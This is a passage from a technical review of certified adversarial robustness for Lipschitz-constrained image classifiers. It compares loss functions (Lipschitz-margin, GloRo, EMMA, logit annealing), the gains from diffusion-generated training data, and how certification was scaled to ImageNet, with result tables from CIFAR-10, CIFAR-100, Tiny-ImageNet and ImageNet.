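The identity in M acts like the shortcut in a linear residual block. If V is zero, then M, C and W are all the identity and the layer passes its input through unchanged, so a stack of eight such layers can start close to the identity and learn gradual changes. The shortcut does not loosen the bound, because each layer is still a single orthogonal matrix.

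### Capacity and overfitting

Dense layers add parameters with little computation. A 3 by 3 convolution with 512 channels has 2.4 million weights, but the network applies them at all 256 positions, which takes about 600 million multiplications per image. A dense layer with 2,048 inputs and outputs has almost twice as many weights but uses each one only once, so it takes 4.2 million multiplications.

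Ordinary classifiers have largely stopped using stacks of big dense layers because these layers overfit easily. Hu and colleagues argue that the Lipschitz bound reduces this risk by limiting how sharply a network's scores can change, regardless of its parameter count. A Lipschitz network therefore cannot memorize an unusual image by changing its scores abruptly nearby, as an unconstrained network can. Giving that image a large margin also affects the scores of every image close to it.

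The protection is only partial, since the larger LipNeXt models did overfit CIFAR-10 when they trained only on its own images.

The benefit of the dense layers also seems to depend on the amount of data. With generated data, the new layers and orthogonalization raised certified accuracy by 5.6 points. Without generated data, they added only 2.3 to 2.9 points, depending on which published figure for CHORD LiResNet one uses.

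## How much did better losses add?

Better losses added little certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 and considerably more at larger radii. On CIFAR-10, new losses raised certified accuracy at 36/255 by 0.9 points in SOC-20, 0.1 in a version of LiResNet and 0.4 in BRONet-L. Together, these gains equal about a tenth of the 14.9-point rise in the record for models trained without generated data. At 108/255, two of the new losses gave certified accuracy three to five points higher than plain cross-entropy did. Raising the target margin increased one network's certified accuracy at that radius by 15 points but lowered its clean accuracy by 7 points.

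### Why cross-entropy leaves margins small

Brau and colleagues divide certified training into building a network with a known Lipschitz constant and training it to produce large margins. Cross-entropy does not directly address the second task because it has no target margin. With two classes, the loss on an image with margin m is log(1 + e^(−m)), and its gradient pushes the margin up with strength 1/(1 + e^m). This strength is close to 1 for an image the network gets badly wrong, 0.5 at a margin of zero, and close to 0 at very large margins.

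An ordinary network can keep lowering its cross-entropy loss by enlarging its weights, but a 1-Lipschitz network cannot. Béthune and colleagues proved that as a network's cross-entropy on a training set approaches zero, its Lipschitz constant must grow without limit, provided the set contains at least two labels. In their experiment on MNIST, the norm of the weights grew fivefold over 25 epochs while validation accuracy stayed at about 99%. Enlarging the weights in this way does not increase the certified radii.

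Singla, Singla and Feizi (2021) argue in *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100* that once the cross-entropy on an image is small, training stops enlarging its margin even if the network has room for a larger one. Whether this happens depends on τ, the multiplier on the scores. With τ = 16, an image with a margin of 0.6, just enough for a certificate at 108/255, receives less than a ten-thousandth of the push toward a larger margin that a badly misclassified image receives. With τ = 1, it still receives 35%, so enlarging its margin competes with correcting misclassified images. In both cases, the scale of the scores determines which images gain margin, regardless of the radius being certified.

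A network cannot give every image a large margin. If two images have different labels, their certified radii can add up to at most the distance between them, since otherwise some point would need both labels. A loss for certified training therefore has to determine which images get larger margins.

### Five ways to demand a margin

Most of the later losses subtract an amount from the correct class's score, or add the same amount to every other score, before applying cross-entropy. The correct class must then outscore the others by that much more to reach the same loss.

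In 2018, Tsuzuku and colleagues introduced Lipschitz-margin training, which adds √2·ε·L to every score except that of the correct class, where ε is the target radius and L is the bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. The correct class then has the highest score only if the network can certify the image at ε. Because L is part of the loss, training can enlarge the margin or reduce L. Estimating L takes about as much computation as adding one image to each batch.

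Li and colleagues trained BCOP with the hinge loss max(0, m₀ − m), where m is an image's margin and m₀ is the target margin. The gradient with respect to m is the same for every image below the target and zero for images above it. The zero gradient leaves more margin for other images, but an image that needs only a little more margin gets the same gradient as one that the network may never classify correctly.

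Certificate regularization, by Singla and colleagues, subtracts a reward from the cross-entropy:

loss = cross-entropy − γ·max(0, m)/√2.

For a 1-Lipschitz network with margin m, the certified radius is m/√2. Without the maximum, the term penalized misclassified images so heavily that correctly classified images ended up with small certificates. The reward grows at a constant rate, so the incentive to increase the margin is just as strong on images that are already safe. The paper gives the coefficient γ as 0.5 in one place and 0.1 in others.

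Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, trained their AOL networks with an offset u and a temperature t:

loss = −t·log p_y, where p = softmax((s − u·e_y)/t).

s is the list of scores, and e_y is a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. For a 1-Lipschitz network, an offset of √2·ε handicaps the correct class by the same amount as Lipschitz-margin training. The paper uses u = √2, which corresponds to a target radius of 1, and t = 1/4. The gradient then stays close to its maximum until the margin reaches about 0.5, more than twice what a certificate at 36/255 requires.

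GloRo assigns the handicap to an extra class, ⊥, which stands for "not certified". If the network predicts class j, the score of the extra class is

s_⊥ = max over i ≠ j of (s_i + ε·K_ji),

where K_ji bounds how fast the gap between classes j and i can change. The network certifies the prediction if s_j is at least s_⊥, and training pushes s_⊥ down like the score of any other wrong class. The maximum selects a single rival, so each training step widens only one gap per image.

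### Exchanging clean accuracy for larger radii

The target margin can change the results more than the choice among these losses. Prach and Lampert trained the smallest of their three AOL models on CIFAR-10 with five offsets, increasing the temperature in proportion to the offset. The table converts each offset into a target radius and gives accuracies in percent.

| Target radius (u/√2) | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 | 1 |
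|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0625 | 79.8 | 45.3 | 16.7 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| 0.25 | 77.4 | 63.0 | 47.6 | 33.0 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 70.4 | 62.6 | 55.0 | 47.9 | 22.2 |
| 4 | 59.8 | 55.5 | 50.9 | 46.5 | 30.8 |
| 16 | 48.2 | 45.2 | 42.2 | 39.4 | 28.6 |

No target is best at every radius. Raising the target from 0.25 to 1 increased certified accuracy by 14.9 points at a radius of 108/255 and by 19.7 points at a radius of 1, but it lowered clean accuracy by 7.0 points and certified accuracy at 36/255 by 0.4 points. Raising it again to 4 helped only at a radius of 1, and a target of 16 gave worse results than 4 in every column.

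At each radius, the best target was roughly two to four times the radius, although the settings were too far apart to locate the optimum precisely. A network probably needs a target this high because its margins are smaller on new images than on its training images.

The same experiment helps explain AOL's record at 108/255. With a target of 0.25, the small AOL model is within 1.4 points of CPL XL in clean accuracy and in certified accuracy at all three radii up to 108/255, where both score 33.0%. The loss therefore probably accounts for most of AOL Large's 16-point lead over CPL XL at that radius.

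Béthune and colleagues found a similar trade-off on CIFAR-10 in 1-Lipschitz networks with only 0.4 million parameters. They adjusted the parameters of cross-entropy, the hinge loss, and a hinge loss with a constant reward for margin. With each loss, settings that gave higher clean accuracy gave lower robust accuracy.

Certificate regularization gained more certified accuracy for each point of clean accuracy lost. Singla and colleagues trained SOC networks at eight depths, from 5 to 40 layers, with and without the regularization term. On average, the term lowered clean accuracy by 0.9 points and raised certified accuracy by 0.7 points at 36/255, 2.7 at 72/255 and 4.7 at 108/255. The gain at 108/255 was at least 4.2 points at every depth. The paper's headline gain of 5.81 points at that radius, for the 15-layer network, includes 1.44 points from a new activation function.

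### EMMA

In the LiResNet paper, Hu and colleagues argued that GloRo's focus on a single rival class becomes inefficient when there are many classes. During the first 100 epochs, the closest rival changed from one epoch to the next for more than 30% of the images in Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, and for about 10% of those in CIFAR-10. While training pushes one rival down, another can catch up, so one epoch may undo the progress of the previous one.

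Their loss, EMMA (Efficient Margin Maximization), gives every rival its own handicap:

loss = −log( e^(s_y) / Σ_i e^(s_i + ε_i·K_yi) ).

For each rival i, the radius ε_i is

ε_i = (s_y − s_i)/K_yi, clipped to the range from 0 to ε.

Before clipping, this is the radius at which the network can currently certify the image against class i. The penalty ε_i·K_yi therefore never exceeds the lead the correct class already has. The penalty is zero for the correct class.

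For example, if the final layer's weight vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, and the network before it is 1-Lipschitz, then K is √2 for any pair of classes. The target radius in this example is 0.282, or 72/255, which Hu and colleagues used for the second half of training after raising the target steadily from a tenth of 36/255. The table shows the penalty for three score gaps and compares the result with a loss that always applies the full target.

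| Score gap | Gap/√2 | ε_i after clipping | Penalty | Gap left with EMMA | Gap left with fixed target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.354 | 0.282 | 0.399 | 0.101 | 0.101 |
| 0.1 | 0.071 | 0.071 | 0.100 | 0 | −0.299 |
| −0.1 | −0.071 | 0 | 0 | −0.100 | −0.499 |

With a gap of 0.5, the network already certifies the image beyond the target radius, so EMMA clips the radius to 0.282. The correct class still leads by 0.101 after the full penalty. With a gap of 0.1, the radius is only 0.071, and the penalty cancels the lead exactly. With a gap of −0.1, the network misclassifies the image, so EMMA applies no penalty and reduces to ordinary cross-entropy. EMMA therefore trains the network to classify an image correctly before training it to be robust on that image.

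Whenever the current radius is between zero and the target, the rival's penalized score exactly equals s_y. With two classes, the loss is then log 2, or 0.693, whatever the gap between s_y and s_i. Training still makes progress because it treats ε_i as a constant when it computes the gradient. If the gradient also passed through ε_i, s_i would cancel out of the loss.

With ε_i held constant, each training step raises the correct class's score, lowers the rival class's score and reduces the Lipschitz constant K. The push to reduce K is proportional to ε_i times the rival class's softmax probability. In the example, it is about four times as strong for the image with a gap of 0.5 as for the one with a gap of 0.1. EMMA therefore constrains the network only lightly while most of its margins are still small.

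Hu and colleagues also tried the fixed target. It constrained the network more strongly, so they had to use weaker data augmentation or a smaller target radius to avoid underfitting. The networks then tended to overfit, with a wider gap between clean and certified accuracy and worse results overall. Hu and colleagues give no figures for this comparison.

They did publish a comparison with an earlier GloRo loss based on TRADES, an adversarial training method that balances clean accuracy against robustness. They used two networks, each with 12 blocks of 256 channels, and measured certified accuracy at 36/255.

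| Dataset | Network | Clean, earlier loss | Clean, EMMA | Certified, earlier loss | Certified, EMMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Plain convolutional | 71.7 | 72.5 | 58.8 | 59.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | LiResNet | 79.6 | 80.4 | 66.2 | 66.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | Plain convolutional | 53.4 | 50.6 | 34.0 | 35.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | LiResNet | 57.8 | 54.2 | 37.3 | 37.8 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Plain convolutional | 42.2 | 40.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
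| Tiny-ImageNet | LiResNet | 45.8 | 43.6 | 28.8 | 30.3 |

Certified accuracy rose by 0.1 to 0.4 points on CIFAR-10, 0.5 to 1.0 on CIFAR-100 and 0.8 to 1.5 on Tiny-ImageNet. (An appendix gives the last figure in the table as 30.0 instead of 30.3, which would reduce the largest gain to 1.2.) The gains grew with the number of classes, which fits the argument about changing rivals. However, EMMA also introduced the adaptive radius, and the experiment does not separate the effects of the two changes.

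Clean accuracy rose by 0.8 points on CIFAR-10 but fell by 2.2 to 3.6 points on the other two datasets. On those two, EMMA partly traded clean accuracy for certified accuracy, as a larger AOL offset does.

### Logit annealing

Lai and colleagues designed the loss for BRONet around the idea that a Lipschitz network has only a limited amount of margin to distribute. Their theorem uses the ramp loss, which is 1 for a misclassified image, 0 for an image whose margin is at least θ, and falls in a straight line in between. Let R be the average ramp loss on n training images and P_e the network's error rate on new images. Let C be the Rademacher complexity of the ramp loss over all the networks that training could produce, which measures how closely its values can follow random signs. With probability at least 1 − δ,

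R ≥ P_e − 2C − 3·√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

If the networks are too constrained to fit noise, C is small, and the training margins cannot be much better than the error rate on new images allows. Lai and colleagues add that C is at most L/θ times the average length of an image, so a smaller Lipschitz constant lowers this bound. They also show that certificate regularization is equivalent to minimizing the average ramp loss when γ matches the largest margin, so the same limit applies to it.

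The theorem supports the direction of the argument but gives no useful number for CIFAR-10. An image whose values are all 0.5 has a length of 27.7. With L = 1 and θ = 1, the ceiling on C for such images is 27.7, and the lower bound on R is about −55, which rules nothing out because R can never be negative. The trained networks provide better evidence. Lai and colleagues found no training image with a margin above 2.0, even when they increased γ.

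They also criticize how certificate regularization distributes margin. Its gradient jumps when an image goes from misclassified to correctly classified. The gradient with respect to the probability of the correct class also grows without limit as that probability approaches 1, so the safest images can dominate a batch. The gradient with respect to the margin is constant, but it persists after the cross-entropy gradient has faded. Safe images therefore continue to compete for margin on either measure.

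Their alternative, the logit annealing loss, reduces the push on images that already have a large margin:

loss = −T·(1 − p_y)^β·log p_y, where p = softmax((s − ξ·e_y)/T).

The offset ξ and temperature T come from AOL's loss. The new factor, (1 − p_y)^β, follows the focal loss, which gives less weight to easy examples. Lai and colleagues normally use T = 0.75, ξ = 2 and β = 5. With these values and only one competing class, the factor falls from 0.65 at a margin of 0.2 to 0.31 at a margin of 1 and 0.03 at a margin of 2.

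On CIFAR-100, logit annealing produced the intended distribution of certified radii. The median radius was 0.258 with cross-entropy, 0.275 with certificate regularization and 0.284 with logit annealing. Certificate regularization raised the variance of the radii from 0.073 to 0.100, while logit annealing raised it only to 0.080.

The next table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when Lai and colleagues switched a network's loss to logit annealing. The first row compares it with plain cross-entropy in a small ten-layer network of BRO layers. In the other rows, the earlier loss was presumably EMMA. They also kept EMMA alongside the new loss to control the unconstrained first layers of BRONet.

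| Network | Dataset | Generated data | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-layer network | CIFAR-10 | No | −0.6 | +1.3 | +2.4 | +3.4 |
| BRONet-M | CIFAR-10 | No | +0.7 | +0.8 | −0.7 | −2.0 |
| BRONet-L | CIFAR-10 | No | +0.6 | +0.4 | +0.1 | −0.5 |
| CHORD LiResNet | CIFAR-10 | Yes | −0.3 | 0.0 | +0.9 | +1.1 |
| BRONet-L | CIFAR-100 | No | +0.7 | 0.0 | +0.5 | +1.1 |
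| BRONet | Tiny-ImageNet | No | +0.7 | +2.1 | +1.9 | +2.0 |
| CHORD LiResNet | ImageNet | No | +0.5 | +1.3 | +1.6 | +1.8 |
| CHORD LiResNet | ImageNet | Yes | +0.1 | +1.0 | +1.6 | +1.7 |

Compared with cross-entropy, both logit annealing and certificate regularization slightly lowered clean accuracy and raised certified accuracy, with larger gains at larger radii. In a direct comparison on CIFAR-100, using SOC, LOT and BRO layers at three widths each, logit annealing beat certificate regularization by an average of 0.6 points in certified accuracy at 36/255. The differences ranged from 0.0 to 1.1 points.

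In the large networks, the improvement over the earlier loss was less consistent on CIFAR-10. Without generated data, BRONet-M gained 0.8 points at 36/255 but lost 2.0 at 108/255. With generated data, CHORD LiResNet gained nothing at 36/255 and 1.1 points at 108/255. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that their results at large radii are inconsistent. On Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet, certified accuracy rose at every radius with no loss of clean accuracy.

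Annealing may directly cause the drop in certified accuracy at 108/255, because it weakens the push toward larger margins on the images certified at that radius. A test of the exponent β on CIFAR-100 is consistent with this. Raising β from 1 to 7 changed certified accuracy at 36/255 by at most 0.24 points, but lowered it at 108/255 from 17.2% to 16.1%.

Lai and colleagues tuned the loss settings on CIFAR-100 with the small network and reused them for other datasets, so better settings might produce larger gains. It is also unclear how much the annealing factor contributes, because they report results only for β from 1 to 7, not for β = 0, where the formula becomes AOL's loss. The offset and temperature they took from AOL may therefore account for much of the improvement.

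## How much did generated training data add?

Generated images raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255 by about 3 points in LiResNet, 6 in LipNeXt and 8 to 9 in CHORD LiResNet. For CHORD LiResNet, that gain is larger than the gain from any new layer, new loss or increase in training time at the same radius. At 108/255, generated images added 11 to 12 points in the three most recent networks. This is most likely because CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, which large Lipschitz networks start to overfit.

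### How the images are made

A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from images. It makes a new image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. Researchers train the diffusion model on the same 50,000 images that the classifier learns from, then sample a million or more new ones. The model takes a class as input, so an image sampled as a frog gets the label "frog" even if it looks like something else.

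The use of generated images comes from adversarial training, where extra photographs from a much larger collection had improved robustness. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) showed that images from a generative model trained only on the original dataset could provide much of the same improvement. Even images sampled from a Gaussian distribution helped somewhat.

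Hu and colleagues generated training images for LiResNet with a diffusion model called IDDPM. They described the result as using no external data because IDDPM had learned only from the original training set. For CHORD LiResNet, they switched to a newer model, EDM, whose CIFAR-10 images are statistically closer to real ones. EDM's images have a Fréchet inception distance, a standard measure of that difference, of 1.79, compared with 3.27 for IDDPM.

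They also filtered the generated images. They retrained the last layer of a classifier on CIFAR-10, where it reached 94% test accuracy. Other researchers had pretrained this classifier on 940 million outside images. They used it to estimate the probability that each generated image belonged to its labeled class, and discarded the 20% of images with the lowest probabilities.

The diffusion model in the CHORD LiResNet pipeline was trained only on CIFAR-10, but the pipeline selected generated images using a classifier trained on 940 million other images. "No external data" is therefore not a strictly accurate description of the pipeline. LipNeXt uses the same generated images, so the same qualification applies to its 81.7% record.

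### What each step of the pipeline added

Hu and colleagues trained CHORD LiResNet with several versions of the pipeline. The table gives certified accuracy at 36/255, in percent.

| Generator | Filtered | Real to generated images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 to 0 | 69.2 | 39.0 |
| IDDPM | No | 1 to 1 | 75.6 | 46.5 |
| IDDPM | Yes | 1 to 1 | 75.9 | 47.6 |
| EDM | No | 1 to 1 | 76.1 | 47.3 |
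| EDM | Yes | 1 to 1 | 76.5 | 48.5 |
| EDM | Yes | 1 to 2 | 77.1 | 49.2 |
| EDM | Yes | 1 to 3 | 78.1 | 50.1 |
| EDM | Yes | 0 to 1 | 75.4 | 47.6 |

On CIFAR-10, the simplest pipeline provided 6.4 of the 8.9 points. The better generator and the filter together added 0.9, and raising the share of generated images from half to three quarters added 1.6.

The filter alone added 0.3 to 0.4 points on CIFAR-10, so the outside images it relied on probably contributed little to the record. It added 1.1 to 1.2 points on CIFAR-100. Hu and colleagues explain the larger gain by noting that with 100 classes, more of the generated images fail to match their labels.

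Training on generated images alone gave 75.4%, which is 6.2 points better than training on real images alone. The best mixture of the two was another 2.7 points higher, so the real images contributed something the generated ones lacked.

Some of the gain could come from extra training, because adding three generated images for every real one may quadruple the number of images per epoch.

### Generated data with equal training

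Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data*, ruled out this effect by using 50,000 images in every epoch. In runs with generated data, 70% of those were unfiltered images from EDM. They drew these generated images from pools of seven sizes, between 50,000 and 10 million images.

The ℓ2 experiments used LOT with 10, 20 and 40 layers (S, M and L) and four small versions of LiResNet, the largest with 18 blocks of 256 channels. Training lasted 200, 400 and 600 epochs for LOT and 800, 1,600 and 2,400 for LiResNet. The table gives certified accuracy (%) at radius 36/255 for the shortest and longest runs. The figures with generated data are the best results from pools of 1, 5 and 10 million generated images.

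| Network | Short run, real only | Short run, with generated | Long run, real only | Long run, with generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOT-S | 63.5 | 66.2 | 63.8 | 68.1 |
| LOT-M | 63.4 | 67.0 | 63.6 | 68.7 |
| LOT-L | 64.5 | 67.6 | 64.4 | 69.1 |
| LiResNet-XS | 63.4 | 65.6 | 64.1 | 66.6 |
| LiResNet-S | 64.3 | 66.2 | 64.8 | 67.1 |
| LiResNet-M | 64.8 | 66.6 | 64.9 | 67.6 |
| LiResNet-L | 65.1 | 67.1 | 65.2 | 68.1 |

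Generated data improved every network, although the amount of training was the same with and without it. In the long runs, the average gain was 4.7 points for LOT and 2.6 for LiResNet.

Longer training helped mainly with generated data. Tripling the number of epochs added only 0.2 points for LOT and 0.3 for LiResNet with real images alone, but 1.7 and 1.0 with generated images. Extra training is therefore unlikely to explain much of CHORD LiResNet's gain from generated data.

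Generated data also changed which network did better. LiResNet led LOT 65.2% to 64.5% with real images alone, but LOT led 69.1% to 68.1% with generated data. Altstidl and colleagues ran each configuration only once and warn that a different random seed or learning rate schedule can change the result by 0.5 to 1 points. They recommend comparing certified networks with generated data, because a ranking based on real images alone may change when generated data is added.

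Beyond about one million generated images, more made little difference, whatever the size of the network. In a 600-epoch run, LOT trains on 21 million generated images in total, so it sees each image in a pool of one million about 21 times. It sees each real image 180 times, compared with 600 times without generated data. (Adversarial training, by contrast, has continued to gain up to 100 million generated images.)

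Altstidl and colleagues also compared the best LOT networks trained with and without generated data on each of the 10,000 test images. Adding generated data gained 698 certified images and lost 246. Of the 698, the network trained only on real images had already classified 573 correctly, but with too small a margin to certify them. Clean accuracy rose by 4.2 points and certified accuracy by 4.5, so the share of images classified correctly but not certified barely changed.

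### Do larger networks gain more?

The next table shows how much generated data raised each accuracy in the record-setting networks, in percentage points.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 49 | +0.8 | +3.2 | – | – |
| BRONet-L | 68 | +5.6 | +7.7 | +10.2 | +12.0 |
| CHORD LiResNet | 83 | +6.0 | +8.3 | +10.3 | +10.6 |
| LipNeXt | 256 | +3.2 | +6.0 | +9.2 | +11.6 |

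CHORD LiResNet's gain at 36/255 is 8.9 points when measured against Hu and colleagues' own figure for training on real images alone. In every network, certified accuracy rose more than clean accuracy, so the share of images classified correctly but not certified fell, unlike in LOT.

Larger networks did not consistently gain more from generated data. LipNeXt has three times as many parameters as CHORD LiResNet, but its certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 rose less, partly because it was already 3.4 points higher when both were trained only on real images.

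LiResNet's small gain is not directly comparable either, because LiResNet used the older pipeline. With unfiltered IDDPM images, CHORD LiResNet gained 6.4 points, still twice as much as LiResNet. If LiResNet also used equal numbers of real and generated images, the better pipeline therefore accounts for 2.5 of the 5.7 points between the two networks' gains. The other 3.2 points could come from CHORD LiResNet's large dense layers, but Hu and colleagues also trained that network for a larger radius. Training for larger margins may make a network overfit a small dataset more easily, so the dense layers may not explain all of the remaining difference.

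Network size had little effect on the gain from generated data among the small networks that Altstidl and colleagues tested. In the long training runs, the smallest LiResNet gained 2.5 points and the largest 2.9, and the medium LOT gained more than the large one.

LipNeXt provides the clearest evidence that larger networks gain more from generated data. Adding it raised the certified accuracy of a network with 256 million parameters from 73.2% to 79.2%, a gain of 6.0 points. A network with 512 million parameters reached 81.7% with generated data. It would probably have scored below 73.2% without it, since LipNeXt models above 256 million parameters did worse than the smaller network when trained on real images alone. The larger network therefore probably gained at least 8.5 points.

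### What is a doubling of the data worth?

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, measured the effect of dataset size by training 1-Lipschitz networks on subsets of CIFAR-10. They trained for proportionally more epochs on smaller subsets to keep the total amount of training constant. Each doubling of the dataset raised certified accuracy at 36/255 by about 5 points. More training on the same images helped much less, and its benefit shrank as training went on.

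Accuracy grows roughly logarithmically with the amount of data, so each doubling adds about the same amount of accuracy. This trend cannot continue indefinitely in either direction. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was barely above chance with very few images, and on MNIST it flattened as it approached 100%.

Prach and Lampert do not know why the relationship is logarithmic, but they suggest two reasons. The first is that the prediction for a test image may depend only on a few similar training images. The chance that the nth training image is one of them is then proportional to 1/n, and the sum of these chances grows like a logarithm. The second is that the distance from a test image to its nearest training image shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d), where n is the number of training images and d is the effective number of dimensions in which the images vary. They estimate d at about 28 for CIFAR-10,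 so doubling the dataset shortens the distance by only 2.4%, and the distance falls almost linearly with the logarithm of n.

The trend continued with generated images, but the gains eventually diminished for 1-Lipschitz networks of a fixed size. Adding one million images to the original 50,000 is about 4.4 doublings, which would add 22 points at the original rate of 5 points per doubling. CHORD LiResNet gained 8 to 9 points, about what 110,000 to 120,000 more real images would add at that rate. This is a rough estimate because the rate was measured on smaller networks and fewer than 50,000 images.

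Prach and Lampert also offer a reason why robust classifiers need so much data. They construct a problem in which each input has many large features and one tiny one. The large features determine the label through an arbitrary rule that a learner can discover only by seeing most of the possible combinations. The tiny feature also reveals the label, so an ordinary classifier can use it to be right every time, but a small perturbation can erase it. A robust classifier must therefore learn the rule, and the number of examples it needs grows exponentially with the number of features.

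CIFAR-10 somewhat resembles this problem. Prach and Lampert split the images into 3,072 principal components, independent patterns ordered by how much of the variation between images they explain. They trained an ordinary network and a 1-Lipschitz network on different subsets of these components. All figures are percentages.

| Components kept | Share of variance | Ordinary network, test accuracy | 1-Lipschitz network, certified at 36/255 |
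|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72 | 43 | 31 |
| 1–512 | 98 | 91 | 61 |
| 513–3,072 | 2 | 85 | 9 |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74 | 86 | 35 |
| All | 100 | 94 | 62 |

The last 2,560 components contain only 2% of the variance, but an ordinary network can reach 85% accuracy from them alone. A small perturbation can change these components completely, so a 1-Lipschitz network can certify almost nothing with them and has to rely on the higher-variance ones. More examples help it learn how those relate to the classes.

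### Easier images or less overfitting?

In the CHORD LiResNet paper, Hu and colleagues attribute the gain from generated data to limited capacity. They argue that a Lipschitz network underfits and uses much of its capacity on hard images, such as outliers and images near the boundary between classes. Generated images are easier on average, since training accuracy rises faster on them. Adding them reduces the share of hard images and leaves more capacity for learning a robust boundary.

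In the LipNeXt paper, Hu and colleagues give almost the opposite explanation, that generated data counteracts robust overfitting. That would mean the networks had too much capacity for 50,000 images.

The experiments with different amounts of generated data favor the second explanation. Altstidl and colleagues drew 70% of the images in every epoch from the generated pool, whatever its size, so the mixture was equally easy in each case and only the variety of images changed. Accuracy continued to improve until the pool reached about a million images. If easier images were the whole explanation, a pool of 50,000 should have worked as well.

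The gap between training and test accuracy supports the same conclusion. In *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, an earlier version of the study, Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023) found that networks with a larger gap before generated data was added gained more from it. They also tested SortNet, which certifies against perturbations limited separately for each input value, with and without dropout, a method that reduces overfitting by switching off random units during training. With real images alone, removing dropout lowered certified accuracy from 39.7% to 37.4%. With generated images, removing it raised the best result from 41.3% to 41.7% after the same number of epochs. The generated images seem to have reduced overfitting as dropout does, but without restricting the network.

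Prach and Lampert showed that 1-Lipschitz networks can overfit CIFAR-10. They trained a fully connected network for 3,000 epochs with a large target margin and without data augmentation, the random cropping and flipping that normally varies the training images. The network certified almost every training image, even at a radius of 1, so its capacity did not limit its certified accuracy. It did much worse on test images at every radius.

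Altstidl and colleagues concluded that robust overfitting was not a problem in their networks. Certified accuracy at the end of training was always within 0.5 points of its peak, so training for too long did little harm. But a network can have a large gap between training and test accuracy without getting worse late in the run. Their networks were also much smaller than the LipNeXt models that lost accuracy when they were made larger.

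Capacity may still have limited the earlier networks. LiResNet could not overfit CIFAR-10 under its usual training settings and gained only 3.2 points from generated data. Prach and Lampert also point out that a network large enough to fit 50,000 images may be too small to benefit from many more. The gain from doubling LipNeXt's size when training with generated data supports this.

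## What made certification work on ImageNet?

LiResNet produced the first deterministic certificates on ImageNet in 2023 because it needed much less memory than networks of orthogonal convolutions. It split each image into a small grid of patches, controlled its layers' norms with a penalty in the loss, and certified 35.0% of the validation images at radius 36/255. Most of the later rise to 41.2% came from training on 2 million generated images, which added about 3 points to each of two networks, and from LipNeXt's design, which made it practical to train networks with 1 to 2 billion parameters. Certified accuracy is still far lower than on CIFAR-10, partly because ImageNet has 100 times as many classes.

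### Why orthogonal layers did not fit

In the LiResNet paper, Hu and colleagues write that hardware, not a theoretical limit, kept earlier methods from working on ImageNet. Of those methods, they could train only GloRo to convergence on their hardware.

Memory was the main problem. Cayley and LOT compute a separate matrix for each spatial frequency, and a feature map has as many frequencies as positions. Lai and colleagues estimate that, to compute one layer's weights for a feature map of s by s positions and c channels, Cayley stores about 1.5·s²·c² numbers and LOT stores about 4·s²·c² for each Newton step. An ordinary 3 by 3 convolution has 9·c² weights, whatever the size of the image. The table applies these estimates to a single layer, with four bytes per number and ten Newton steps.

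| Feature map | Channels | Ordinary convolution | Cayley | LOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 (CIFAR-10 image) | 64 | 0.15 MB | 25 MB | 0.7 GB |
| 224 × 224 (ImageNet crop) | 64 | 0.15 MB | 1.2 GB | 33 GB |
| 16 × 16 (LiResNet on ImageNet) | 588 | 12 MB | 0.5 GB | 14 GB |

Lai and colleagues reached this limit well below ImageNet's resolution. On the 64 by 64 images of Tiny-ImageNet, their ten-layer LOT networks with 48 or 64 initial channels ran out of memory on 48-gigabyte graphics cards. SOC avoids the separate matrices, but it stores several intermediate feature maps for every image in the batch, and at ImageNet's full resolution each map is 49 times as large as on CIFAR-10.

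Training time was another obstacle. ImageNet has about 26 times as many training images as CIFAR-10, and the images are larger, so an epoch at full resolution covers about 1,250 times as many pixels.

### How LiResNet reached 35.0%

Like a vision transformer, LiResNet's first layer divides a 224 × 224 crop into non-overlapping patches of 14 × 14 pixels. This gives a 16 × 16 grid, the same size LiResNet uses on CIFAR-10, so the rest of the network needs little more computation per image than it does on CIFAR-10. Each patch contains 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 numbers, and the network has 588 channels, so the first layer can in principle keep all the information in the image.

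Even with patches, some orthogonal layers would need too much memory. A single LOT layer of LiResNet's width would still take about 14 GB, as the last row of the table shows. GloRo avoids this memory use because it leaves the weights unconstrained and controls their norms through the loss. The linear residual block keeps the resulting bound reasonably tight.

Hu and colleagues trained the ImageNet model for 400 epochs on eight A100 graphics cards. The LipNeXt paper, also by Hu and colleagues, reports that an epoch takes 5.3 minutes on eight newer H100 cards, so the full run would take about 35 hours on those cards. The model averaged 45.6% clean accuracy and 35.0% certified accuracy over three runs.

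Certifying all 50,000 validation images took less than a minute. At the speed Cohen and colleagues reported, randomized smoothing would have needed 64 days.

### What the next two networks changed

CHORD LiResNet raised certified accuracy from 35.0% to 38.3%. Hu and colleagues had both changed the network and added 2 million images from a diffusion model, so their result does not show how much each change contributed. When Lai and colleagues later retrained the network, it reached 35.3% with real images alone and 38.4% with 2 million images from a newer generator, EDM2. Generated data therefore accounted for almost all of the gain. The large dense layers, which had helped considerably on CIFAR-10, seem to have added only about 0.3 points on ImageNet.

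BRONet started from this retrained network. The table shows the effect of each change, with every row including the changes above it.

| Change | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (CHORD LiResNet, real images) | 47.3 | 35.3 | 25.1 | 16.9 |
| Logit annealing loss | 47.8 | 36.6 | 26.7 | 18.7 |
| ℓ2-norm pooling | 48.8 | 37.1 | 26.8 | 18.8 |
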